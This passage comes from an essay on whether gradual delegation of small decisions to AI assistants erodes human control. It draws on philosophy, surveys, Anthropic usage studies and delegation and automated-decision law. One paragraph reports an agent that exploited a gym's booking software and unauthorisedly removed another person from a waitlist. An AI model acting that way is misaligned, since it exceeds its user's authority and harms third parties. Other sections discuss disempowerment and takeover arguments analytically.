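Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation both depend on the state, so people would have to rely on it even more than they do now. He also doubted that those with formal power would keep real power. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, for instance, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another participant objected that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual slide. The history gives some support to both views. The threat of force did much to break the monarchy's power, but the surviving ceremonies show that a title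 can long outlast the authority that went with it.

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to reliable AI could be a great improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent. This reply is somewhat persuasive if only good results matter, but less so to someone who, like Mill or Pettit, thinks that people lose something when they live under another's control, even if whoever controls them treats them well.

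Another objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also respond to what they think a new technology will do to them, by forming movements, demanding laws and sometimes refusing to use it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Davidson adds that a slow process leaves time to understand the problem and respond.

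These replies are strongest when a loss is visible and its victims can organise, as when a large employer replaces its staff, and weaker when each step is too small to provoke anyone. Ithaca's travellers protested when the trains stopped, but they had seen no cause for alarm while they were taking the bus. Voting also protects people less if software selects which problems their representatives hear about.

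*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that reasonable individual decisions can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise what machines do. But it notes that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules, so dependence does not have to lead to disempowerment. The loss would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

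### Whether a difference needs a sharp boundary

If the loss is gradual, when does it happen? The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with his "Tale of the Slave", which runs in the opposite direction, from less freedom to more. In the first of nine cases, you are a slave at the mercy of a brutal master. The master becomes kinder and follows rules. Later he demands only three days' work a week, and then he lets you work in the city if you send him three-sevenths of your wages.

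Next the master hands his power to his 10,000 other slaves, who vote on what everyone must do, including how much of your wages to take. They let you argue your case, then promise to count your vote if they are tied, and finally add it to their own. Nozick asked which step made it no longer the tale of a slave.

Few readers can confidently name the step at which the slave becomes free, and Nozick used this difficulty to suggest that a citizen whom the majority can always outvote may still be a kind of slave. A defender of agents could use the same method to argue that because no single handover ends Ruth's control over her life, she must still be in control after a thousand of them. Both arguments rely on the assumption that if no single step makes the difference, the beginning and the end must be alike. Growing up is a counterexample, because a toddler is very different from a forty-year-old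 even though no single day turns a child into an adult.

A blurred boundary makes it harder to know where to stop. Countries that set the voting age at 18 know that people don't suddenly become wise on their 18th birthday, but they need to draw a line somewhere. Quinn's self-torturer does the same when he decides to stop at 50. Anyone who limits what an agent may do will likewise face the complaint that the next step would have been just as harmless as the last.

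The steps in a series can also differ in kind. Nozick's steps include kinder treatment, more free time and a vote, but you never gain the right to leave. Someone who asks only how well the master treats you might miss this, although it matters a great deal to whether you are free.

Suppose Ruth, a parent, lets her agent draft replies, then send the routine ones, then choose which messages she sees. The other parents do the same, and their agents begin to arrange meetings among themselves. Finally, the school stops accepting messages from anyone without an agent. Until then, Ruth could have gone back to handling her own messages over a weekend, though each step would have made it more awkward. The school's decision removes that option, even if her judgement is still good.

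## What people hand over to AI systems in practice

Ruth and her school are imaginary, but millions of people now use AI assistants and agents. Pollsters have asked people what they would hand over to these systems, and researchers have examined records of what people actually hand over.

### What people say they would hand over

Surveys differ widely on how much of their shopping people would hand over to AI. In a YouGov poll reported by Coupons in the News, only 9% of shoppers said they would be comfortable letting AI even add items to their basket. Accenture surveyed 4,048 US consumers for its holiday report, summarised in ConsumerAffairs' *Nearly 3 in 10 shoppers trust AI more than themselves*, and 58% said they would let an agent complete tasks for them, 22% would let it decide what to buy, and 8% would let it buy independently. But in a survey for the marketing agency Croud, covered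 in ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them*, 69% said they would let AI buy something without their approval.

Differences in the survey questions probably explain much of the gap. Someone who would let AI reorder milk but not choose a coat could truthfully answer yes to Croud's question and no to Accenture's. A figure for how many people "would let AI shop for them" is therefore nearly meaningless without the question they were asked.

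People are more reluctant to hand over important decisions. In another YouGov poll, 55% of Americans said they definitely would not let AI decide, without human review, whether they got a job. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey found that 74% think AI should play a role in forecasting the weather, but most think it should play no role in relationships or religion.

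How much people want to hand over depends on the task. In the survey of everyday tasks by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted AI to do the entire task in 25.3% of answers about communication, the highest share of the nine areas. In 31.8% of answers about mental health and emotional support, they wanted it to do none of the task. People who trusted the AI more, or had already used AI for the same task, wanted it to do more. After adjusting for such factors, the researchers found no sign that people wanted AI to do less when a task affected the well-being of those they cared about. When people described how they would want AI to do a task, only 8.8% of their answers clearly reserved a right to review, approve or overrule its work, though in many more they asked for help rather than a replacement.

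Usage records show what people do, which can differ from what they say they do. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* describes a study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, between July and October 2025. People mostly gave the agent mundane tasks, such as editing documents, searching for products and managing account settings, and 55% of the requests were for personal use. These users were early adopters of a new product, and the records do not show which tasks they chose to do themselves.

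A task that is minor to the person delegating it can still affect somebody else. The same article describes an Australian man who asked an agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, booked classes weeks before booking opened, and removed a person ahead of him from the list. He had not authorised these methods or decided to take someone else's place.

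### Signs of disempowerment in conversations

The most direct evidence on the erosion claim comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. Sharma worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she would not do so on her own. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but be short of time and let the assistant write a public comment that misstates her view.

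This differs from a lasting loss of ability or standing, since the woman with the misleading comment could write a better one tomorrow. The researchers also say that losing a skill is not disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They say the same of deferring to others, as children do to their parents, unless it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that the person's own values would not support. On this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values as far as he can. Someone could let an assistant choose every meal for a year without being disempowered, as long as the meals suited her.

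A transcript seldom reveals what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had a Claude model rate each relevant conversation on a four-level scale for each of the three kinds. For actions, the scale works roughly like this:

| Rating | What the user hands over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low-stakes or technical tasks | Fixing a fault in some code |
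| Mild | A minor decision, while she stays in charge | Whether to send an email now or tomorrow |
| Moderate | A run of decisions, or a significant one | Whether to apply for a job, what to write, what to wear and when to follow up |
| Severe | Major decisions, or many across her life | What to do about work, relationships, meals and getting up |

A professional gets a moderate rating for asking whether to send a client a status message, then whether Wednesday or Thursday is better, then whether to send it at 11 a.m. or 3 p.m., while saying that he keeps having a different gut feeling. Any one of these questions alone would probably be rated mild. The researchers thus assumed that many tiny handovers can matter more than one, which is part of what anyone making the erosion claim has to prove. Lost learning counts for less on the scale. A student who has AI write her whole science essay gets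 a rating of none because the topic does not involve her values, even though she may learn as little as the Turkish students who let a chatbot solve their practice problems.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

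Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in personal matters. They made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. In software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use, they made up less than 1%.

The actions people handed over were most often about personal relationships. Some repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and the assistant supplied complete messages, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before replying. Many users appeared to send them word for word. Some came back regretting it and said things like "it wasn't me". Trouble therefore seems more likely to come from decisions like Ruth's messages than from ones like her detergent.

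Clear signs of actual harm were much rarer than signs of potential harm. In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found evidence that a user had acted against her values, and in 0.048%, that a user had adopted a false belief. These figures are probably too low, since a user who regrets a message may never tell the assistant. The figures for potential harm could be too high, because a person can ask for a script and then decide not to use it.

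The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users showed that they had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. This is a reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that a person has kept her power. But the satisfied users were not necessarily wrong, since some people may like being told what to do.

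A company that trained its assistant directly on such ratings might encourage disempowering answers. Developers often use a *preference model* instead, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer. When the researchers tested one on 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The assistant may have changed, people may have begun to trust it with more personal matters, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

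All these rates are percentages of conversations, not of people. If 1,000 users have 100 conversations each, a rate of 0.076% gives 76 severe conversations, which could come from 76 people or from one. The researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. If Ruth's agent declined two hundred invitations in two hundred separate sessions, each session might be rated none or mild, and the researchers could not have detected the combined effect. The study also covers only one company's users, and its automated ratings are rough. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates mild from moderate.

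The study is good evidence that most conversations with this assistant posed little immediate danger to people's self-government. The erosion claim is about what happens over years, so the study is weak evidence about it.

### How closely people watch their agents

AI agents leave better records than chatbots of how much control people keep, because the software logs each approval and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such records from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could let it approve everything automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions chose it in more than 40%.

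Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newcomers. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instructions.

Anthropic reads the first pair of figures together as a change of method, in which people stop approving every step and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. The figures are also easy to read as growing surrender. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical than Anthropic and points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. That alone does not show surrender, since half of all turns lasted under about 45 seconds and many may have needed no correction.

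The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing permission, and so has little need to interrupt. If people interrupted only in sessions that ran without approval, doubling the number of such sessions would roughly double the interruptions, even if people watched just as closely as before. Experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start, since people who disliked the agent would have been less likely to reach 750 sessions.

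The reasons people gave for interrupting partly support Anthropic's reading. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so people can intervene less and still get more of what they want. But across Anthropic's other customers, humans had some involvement in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex, which can take hundreds of steps, too many to approve one by one.

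Judging whether users keep real authority, meaning effective control over what happens, requires knowing whether they interrupt at the steps that matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a hint, reporting that users approved 97% of single permission requests but rejected 39% of whole plans. Most single requests probably concern routine commands, whereas a plan settles many later steps at once. People who scrutinise plans and approve the rest with little thought are concentrating on the few important decisions, as the town council should. The risk is that they will also approve an important request without scrutiny because it arrives among routine ones.

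Programmers may be unusually well placed to supervise in this way, because they often see faulty code fail. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) covers more ordinary tasks. Twenty computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw to find a deadline in a folder, email a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule, and check an assignment before submission. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to seek approval first. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for each of the other tasks.

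The assignment carried higher stakes than the email, but the students could inspect the agent's answer before using it. The email went straight to another person and couldn't be recalled. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without showing it to them, though most thought it was adequately written. One admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused. The researchers call this *delegation regret*, meaning unhappiness that an agent acted without permission even though it acted competently.

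A single session with twenty students cannot show how people behave after a year. The students wanted a chance to approve one email, but the coding agent's users were asked for approval many times a day and almost always gave it. People may consider an approval step essential at first, then say yes out of habit after many requests.

### Whether people take decisions back

People often hold back from full delegation. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to check the AI's work in 58.7% of 392 trials, rejected its help in 29.1%, and delegated fully in 12.2%. Even when they trusted the AI highly, they kept some control about four times out of five. In Zhu and colleagues' trading game, players who preferred an adviser to a delegate said they wanted to stay in control.

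Much less is known about what people do after handing something over. Some of the coding agent's users took back a step in the middle of a session, though not a whole class of decisions. About 7% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample came from people who had enough help to continue alone, and another 7% from people who wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing the result.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people delegated to an artificial agent in a game about a risk shared by the whole group. Afterwards, most said they would prefer to play themselves. The review suggests that they may have disliked how unequal the winnings were, which would be an objection to the results rather than to delegation. Their questionnaire answers also do not show that they would have taken the decisions back if they could.

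People may be slow to take decisions back from an AI even when they have good reason. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants delegated more when they were more confident that the AI would be right. When they saw new evidence, they adjusted that confidence in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Suppose a man thinks his agent gets 90% of bookings right, and would make them himself if he thought the figure was below 75%. If the agent's recent mistakes should lower his estimate to 70%, he might lower it only to 80% and keep using the agent.

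The same caution would also stop him from handing over too much after a few good results, so it slows delegation in both directions.

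## How the law separates details from decisions that must stay with people

People can be slow to take back decisions they have handed over, so it matters which decisions the law stops them from handing over. Two bodies of law set such limits. *Delegation law* limits what a legislature may leave to officials, judges or private companies, and American judges have worked on it for two centuries. *Automated-decision law* limits what organisations may leave to machines, and most of it has taken effect since 2018.

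### What Congress may hand over

In American law, the distinction begins with *Wayman v. Southard*, an 1825 Supreme Court case about whether Congress could let federal courts make rules for their own proceedings. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the legislature must regulate "important subjects" entirely by itself, but that on subjects of less interest it may make a general provision and let others "fill up the details". He admitted that nobody had drawn the exact line between the two.

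Marshall gave rules on returning writs and filing declarations as examples of what courts could decide. Any one filing is minor, but someone who misses a filing deadline can lose her case, so whoever writes such rules has some control over who wins. Marshall was content to leave that control to judges, partly because Congress could have made the rules itself.

Since 1928 the Supreme Court has upheld a delegation of power if Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the recipient. Congress must make clear what general policy the recipient should pursue and where its authority ends. This test is easy to meet. According to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, the justices have accepted instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "fair and equitable" prices. The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) describes the doctrine as "remarkably lax",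 since the Court has used it to strike down a statute only twice, both times in 1935.

The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the test by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had required phone companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays that share of its own revenue. The share was 25.2% at the start of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, objected that Congress had set no maximum. The majority answered that Congress had told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which rules out collecting too much as well as too little, and had specified who should benefit and what kinds of service they should get.

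The Court also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when it hands over more power. An agency that can affect the whole national economy needs more guidance than an agency that decides which grain elevators count as "country" elevators. American law therefore measures importance partly by the total reach of a power, even if its effect on each person is small. For example, few customers would think hard about a $5 monthly charge on a phone bill, but on 100 million bills it would come to $6 billion a year.

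A private company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the revenue figures. The FCC reviews these numbers and publishes the resulting share, which counts as approved unless the FCC changes it within 14 days. A lower court suspected that the company had the final say in practice. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the justices relied mostly on the FCC's formal authority, which a busy commission could keep while still publishing whatever numbers it received.

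It can matter whether a decision needs approval first or stands until someone objects. Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* describes a private body that writes binding rules for American horse racing. Congress gave a federal agency the power to change those rules, but they bind everyone unless the agency acts. The same lower court, the Fifth Circuit, held that this still gave a private body too much power. The FCC's company, by contrast, only makes recommendations. Personal agents differ in the same way, since some ask before sending a reply and others send it and leave the user to complain.

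The Fifth Circuit had also argued that two delegations, each lawful, could together be unlawful. This resembles the argument that harmless steps can add up to a harmful total. The Supreme Court rejected it for the phone fund because one rule stops agencies from legislating and the other stops private bodies from governing, so nearly breaking one does not worsen a breach of the other. The justices distinguished an earlier case, in which two layers of job protection had made an official too hard for the president to remove, because each layer there made the same problem worse. American judges therefore accept that permissible steps can add up to a violation, at least when they all weaken the same kind of control.

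The next major case did not change the test. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a statute letting presidents "regulate" imports in an emergency does not let them impose tariffs, although the government had already collected more than $200 billion. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains that three of the six relied partly on the *major questions doctrine*, under which Congress must clearly authorise any action with vast economic and political consequences. The other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. All six protected Congress's authority, but they did not decide how much of it Congress could have delegated.

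In June 2026 the Court also declined to hear a challenge to a law on refrigerants, which Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* described as a chance to change or replace the intelligible-principle test. Another petition, *Pheasant v. United States* (2026), was listed for the justices' conference of 28 September. Gregory Pheasant had ridden a dirt bike without a taillight on federal land in Nevada, which was a crime only because an agency rule required one. Cato Institute's *Congress Can’t Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes*, which supports Pheasant, argues that such powers make one official a "super legislature" for over 240 million acres. Deciding that someone can go to prison for riding without a taillight seems more than a detail, even if the taillight requirement itself looks like one.

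### Essential matters in Germany and the EU

German constitutional judges put more weight on basic rights. In a 1978 ruling on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, they held that parliament must itself make the essential decisions in fundamental areas of law, especially where those decisions affect how people exercise their basic rights. A year earlier they had applied this idea to sex education, ruling that legislators had to settle its aims and main features but could leave lesson planning to others.

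The Federal Constitutional Court has since applied similar reasoning to software. It struck down two state laws that let police analyse stored personal data automatically (Federal Constitutional Court, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). The court held that the legislature itself must limit which data the police may use and which methods of analysis they may apply. The legislature may leave detailed technical and organisational rules to officials, but it must then ensure that they set general criteria, keep reliable records and publish what they decide. Anyone can then check the criteria without waiting for the software to make a mistake.

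A test based on basic rights can miss changes that affect everybody slightly. In 1998 the same court allowed education ministers to introduce new German spelling rules in schools without a statute, because it did not consider the reform essential to the basic rights of pupils or their parents. The judges may well have been right, since people could still understand each other, but almost every schoolchild had to follow rules that no parliament had voted on.

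Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes a similar distinction. A law may let the European Commission supplement or amend only the law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of this power, and it may allow the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, to revoke the power or block particular measures.

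In a 2012 case about border patrols at sea, the EU's highest court explained what makes a rule essential. The Council had used a simplified procedure to adopt rules on stopping, searching and seizing ships. The court annulled them because such powers require political choices and can seriously interfere with people's rights. A rule can therefore be essential, even if it looks technical, because people reasonably disagree about what it should be.

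### Whether an unclear line is any use

Critics have complained for decades that no court has set out a clear test. German lawyers joke that the essential is whatever the constitutional court considers essential. Emory Law's *SCOTUS Analysis* says it is hard to tell how much vagueness or discretion is too much. Even a Cato Institute writer who favours stricter limits admits that the challengers in the phone case offered no workable test, though he believes he has found one. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented in that case, called for "manageable ways" to limit delegation but did not explore them in any depth (Howe and Shemtob, 2025, *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies*).

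The challengers' proposed cap was clear, but the majority pointed out that it would approve a law letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, while rejecting a law with very strict standards but no number. A clear limit is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Someone who let an agent make any decision costing less than £50 would have the same problem, since the agent could turn down every invitation she received.

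Defenders of a vague line can also answer that it influences people who never end up in court. Legislators whose law might be struck down have a reason to state their aims and limits, and judges have a reason to take those limits seriously. In the phone case, the statute let the FCC add its own principles. The majority read this as allowing only principles consistent with the rest of the statute, so the FCC cannot use them to expand its powers. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, lower courts may develop the idea that Congress should give more guidance when it gives more power.

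Counting the laws that judges strike down cannot show how much a rule restrains lawmakers, because judges have no reason to strike down laws that follow it. But Congress has kept using phrases as loose as "public interest", which suggests that the American rule restrains it only a little. The German rule seems to restrain lawmakers more. After the police software ruling, the state of Hesse had until the end of September 2023 to write a stricter law or lose the power altogether.

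### What organisations may leave to machines

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could rely on the contract exception more easily.

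The word "solely" seems to let an organisation easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine suggests. The EU's highest court made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

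The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have little protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain how the agency had reached its score. The judges based their ruling on who decided the outcome in practice, whereas the American judges in the phone case had looked mainly at who had the power to overrule whom.

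Legal protection can apply even to small decisions. In a 2025 case from Austria, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU court held that such a customer is entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used her data. Missing one cheap phone contract may not be a disaster, but being unable to get any can shut a person out of much of ordinary life.

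Britain still treats significant decisions separately but has relaxed its rule on automating them. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, permits most significant decisions to be solely automated as long as people can learn about them, comment, contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that a clerk approves without reading should still count.

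The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, begins with a list of uses. It treats AI as high-risk if an organisation uses it for purposes such as choosing job applicants, deciding who qualifies for public benefits or ranking emergency calls. Article 6(3) then exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system may qualify if it does one of four things:

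- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone reviews it properly;
- prepares for an assessment that comes later.

Under the EU's AI Act, a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption from the high-risk rules. Those rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

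American states also rely on lists. California's privacy regulator defines a "significant decision" as one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or health care. The definition excludes advertising. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the regulator's rules must tell people when they use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in such decisions. They are exempt if a human reviewer does more than sign off on the output. The reviewer must know how to interpret it, consider it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

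Colorado's 2024 AI law, which legislators postponed in 2025, used the term "consequential decision" and added insurance, legal services and essential government services. It exempted narrow procedural tasks, as the EU does. It also exempted ordinary tools such as spell-checkers and calculators, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Lists like these are easier to apply than the phrase "similarly significant", because a business knows whether it is letting a flat. But they leave out friendships, civic life and anything else that legislators did not think to include.

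Somebody also has to update these definitions. The AI Act lets the Commission add or change the conditions for exemption if it has solid evidence that this would be safe, and Parliament or the Council can object. In Britain, ministers may specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, with Parliament's approval. Both powers carry authority because whoever uses them determines which later decisions people will have a right to challenge. Since Article 290 allows the Commission to change only non-essential elements, EU legislators have in effect treated the conditions for exemption as non-essential.

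### The council's letters

The rules on legislatures do not apply to a town council that uses software to sort letters and draft its agenda, but the reasoning behind them can still help to assess this practice.

| Test | What makes a decision important | Likely result for the letter about damp |
|---|---|---|
| American delegation law | How far the power reaches, and whether the legislature set the policy and its limits | Filing is a detail if councillors set the policy behind the headings |
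| German essential-matters doctrine | How much it affects basic rights | Filing is probably a detail, but officials should publish the criteria |
| Article 290 of the EU treaty | Whether it requires political choices or seriously affects rights | Filing is a detail, but the choice of headings may be essential |
| GDPR Article 22 and the British Act | Legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Outside the rules, unless the filing largely decides the tenant's own case |
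| EU AI Act | A listed use that poses a significant risk | Probably not a listed use, and sorting documents is an example of a harmless task |
| California and Colorado | A listed service that someone provides or denies | Probably outside the definitions |

The AI Act's preamble gives, as an example of a narrow procedural task, a system that "classifies incoming documents into categories", which is what the council's software does. That description is sensible for many letters, since nobody loses influence when software separates invoices from job applications. But the heading a letter is filed under can also determine whether councillors learn that twelve complaints have a common cause, and the software then helps set the council's agenda.

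benjosaur suggests a better way to identify harmless steps. If a rule sends every copy of a certain report to a certain email address, a person doing the job correctly could not have done anything else, so automating it takes no freedom from those who decide later. By this standard, sorting letters by postcode is procedural but sorting them by subject, on which careful readers can disagree, often is not. The AI Act's example covers both.

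The council's defence that the software only prepares and the councillors decide seems similar to SCHUFA's. The 2023 ruling could defeat that defence if the software marked one tenant's repair as low priority and the repairs team nearly always followed it, leaving her in a damp flat for the winter. The ruling would be much harder to apply to the agenda, because leaving an item off is not a decision about any particular tenant, even though the councillors may rely on the software as heavily as German banks rely on SCHUFA.

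Delegation law suggests a more practical remedy. Councillors could choose the headings themselves, require the software to flag when several letters come from the same address, and publish both rules. They would not have to read every letter, and a tenant who saw the published headings could point out that "repairs" hides problems affecting a whole building.

### One person at a time

Most automated-decision laws apply when a system has a large effect on an individual. Suppose a law applies only when that effect is greater than *T*. The law would cover a system that has an effect of 2*T* on each of ten people, for a total of 20*T*. It would not cover a system that has an effect of half of *T* on each of ten million people, although the total would be 5,000,000*T*, or 250,000 times as much.

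This is often the right result, because people whose shirts come out slightly grey do not need a hearing, even if there are ten million of them. The law goes wrong when the combined effect of many small decisions matters in its own right, for example when an agent declines half a million more invitations a month, or when letters written with AI make a town seem more united than it is. In either case, no one could show that a significant decision had been made about her, so no one would have a claim under these laws.

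Some rules are exceptions because they consider effects across a whole population. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to society, including harm to public debate and elections. The AI Act places similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. But these rules depend heavily on companies' assessments of their own risks, and neither set would require a small town to examine how its software sorts letters.

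Long before computers, the US Supreme Court distinguished decisions about individuals from rules that affect everyone. In 1908 it held that Denver landowners were entitled to a hearing before officials charged each of them for paving a street. In 1915 it held that nobody was entitled to a hearing when Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule affects many people, they cannot all have a direct voice, and are protected instead by their power over those who make the rule.

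Holmes's reasoning works less well for the council's agenda, because residents can use their votes well only if they and their councillors learn what is going wrong. A company that changes how its agent answers invitations also makes a rule for millions of people who never elected it. They can switch to a competitor, but they have a reason to do so only if they notice the change.

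## Sorting decisions in hard cases

The law is little help in deciding what to leave to a machine, since it mostly concerns large effects on one person. The arguments and evidence about handing over small decisions suggest seven questions. A yes to any of them is a reason for caution.

1. Would a bad choice cost more than the thought saved?
2. Would the whole series of choices be hard to undo?
3. Does the choice settle which options people will have later, or the standard for judging them?
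4. Does it bind other people?
5. Does one system make it for very many people?
6. Does it exercise a judgement the person needs elsewhere?
7. Would it be hard to see the results or take the task back?

The answers are useful for finding the part of a task that needs a person. Counting the yeses would be a mistake, because a yes about a family's rent matters more than a yes about soap.

### Six handovers

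| Reason for caution | Dinner | Filtering messages | Shopping on a budget | News | Council agenda | Benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly if wrong | No | Rarely | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| Series hard to undo | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Often |
| Settles later options or standards | No | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binds others | Hardly | Yes | Hardly | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
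| One system for very many | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If councils share a program | Yes |
| Judgement needed elsewhere | No | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes, for staff |
| Hard to see or take back | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Depends on the design |

Choosing where to eat dinner is an easy decision to hand to an assistant. If the assistant sends a whole town to the same three restaurants, a fourth may go out of business, but until then a diner who likes it can still go there. Someone with a severe nut allergy, however, should call the restaurant herself.

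Weekly shopping is nearly as easy if the agent has a budget. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, point out that a signed spending mandate limits what a failed task can cost. However, it does not prevent small losses within that limit. If an agent spends £90 a week and 5% of that is overpayment, the family loses £234 a year without ever going over budget. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which shoppers whose agents ran on weaker models could end up with systematically worse deals. Twice a year, comparing one week's basket with another shop's prices would show whether the family was overpaying.

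Choosing which friends a user hears from requires much more judgement about her life than removing texts about parcels nobody ordered, and she can't see what she missed. Ruth could take a minute to set a rule that lets her agent hide messages from unknown sellers but never from anyone she has written to.

The order of news stories can affect what voters know, even when each choice between stories seems trivial. If a phone shows one accurate story above another, the reader loses nothing she would notice, and she can scroll down. But suppose she reads ten stories a day, and an update cuts the share about her town's finances from one in ten to one in twenty. She now sees one every two days instead of one a day. She knows less when she votes, and so may thousands of her neighbours, even though no particular story has disappeared. Newspaper editors also choose what goes first, but their readers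 all see the same front page and can argue about it. Personal feeds differ from reader to reader, so outsiders have to measure the effect. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes a way to do this for search engines, with a browser extension that rearranges the results and records how people's clicks change.

The order of a council's agenda matters because time may run out before councillors reach every item. In a two-hour meeting, at fifteen minutes per item, they will reach eight of eleven items. If software always puts a damp building ninth, councillors will never discuss it, even though it is on the agenda. They could let the software set the order if any item they don't reach goes first at the next meeting. They should still decide for themselves what kinds of problem qualify as an item.

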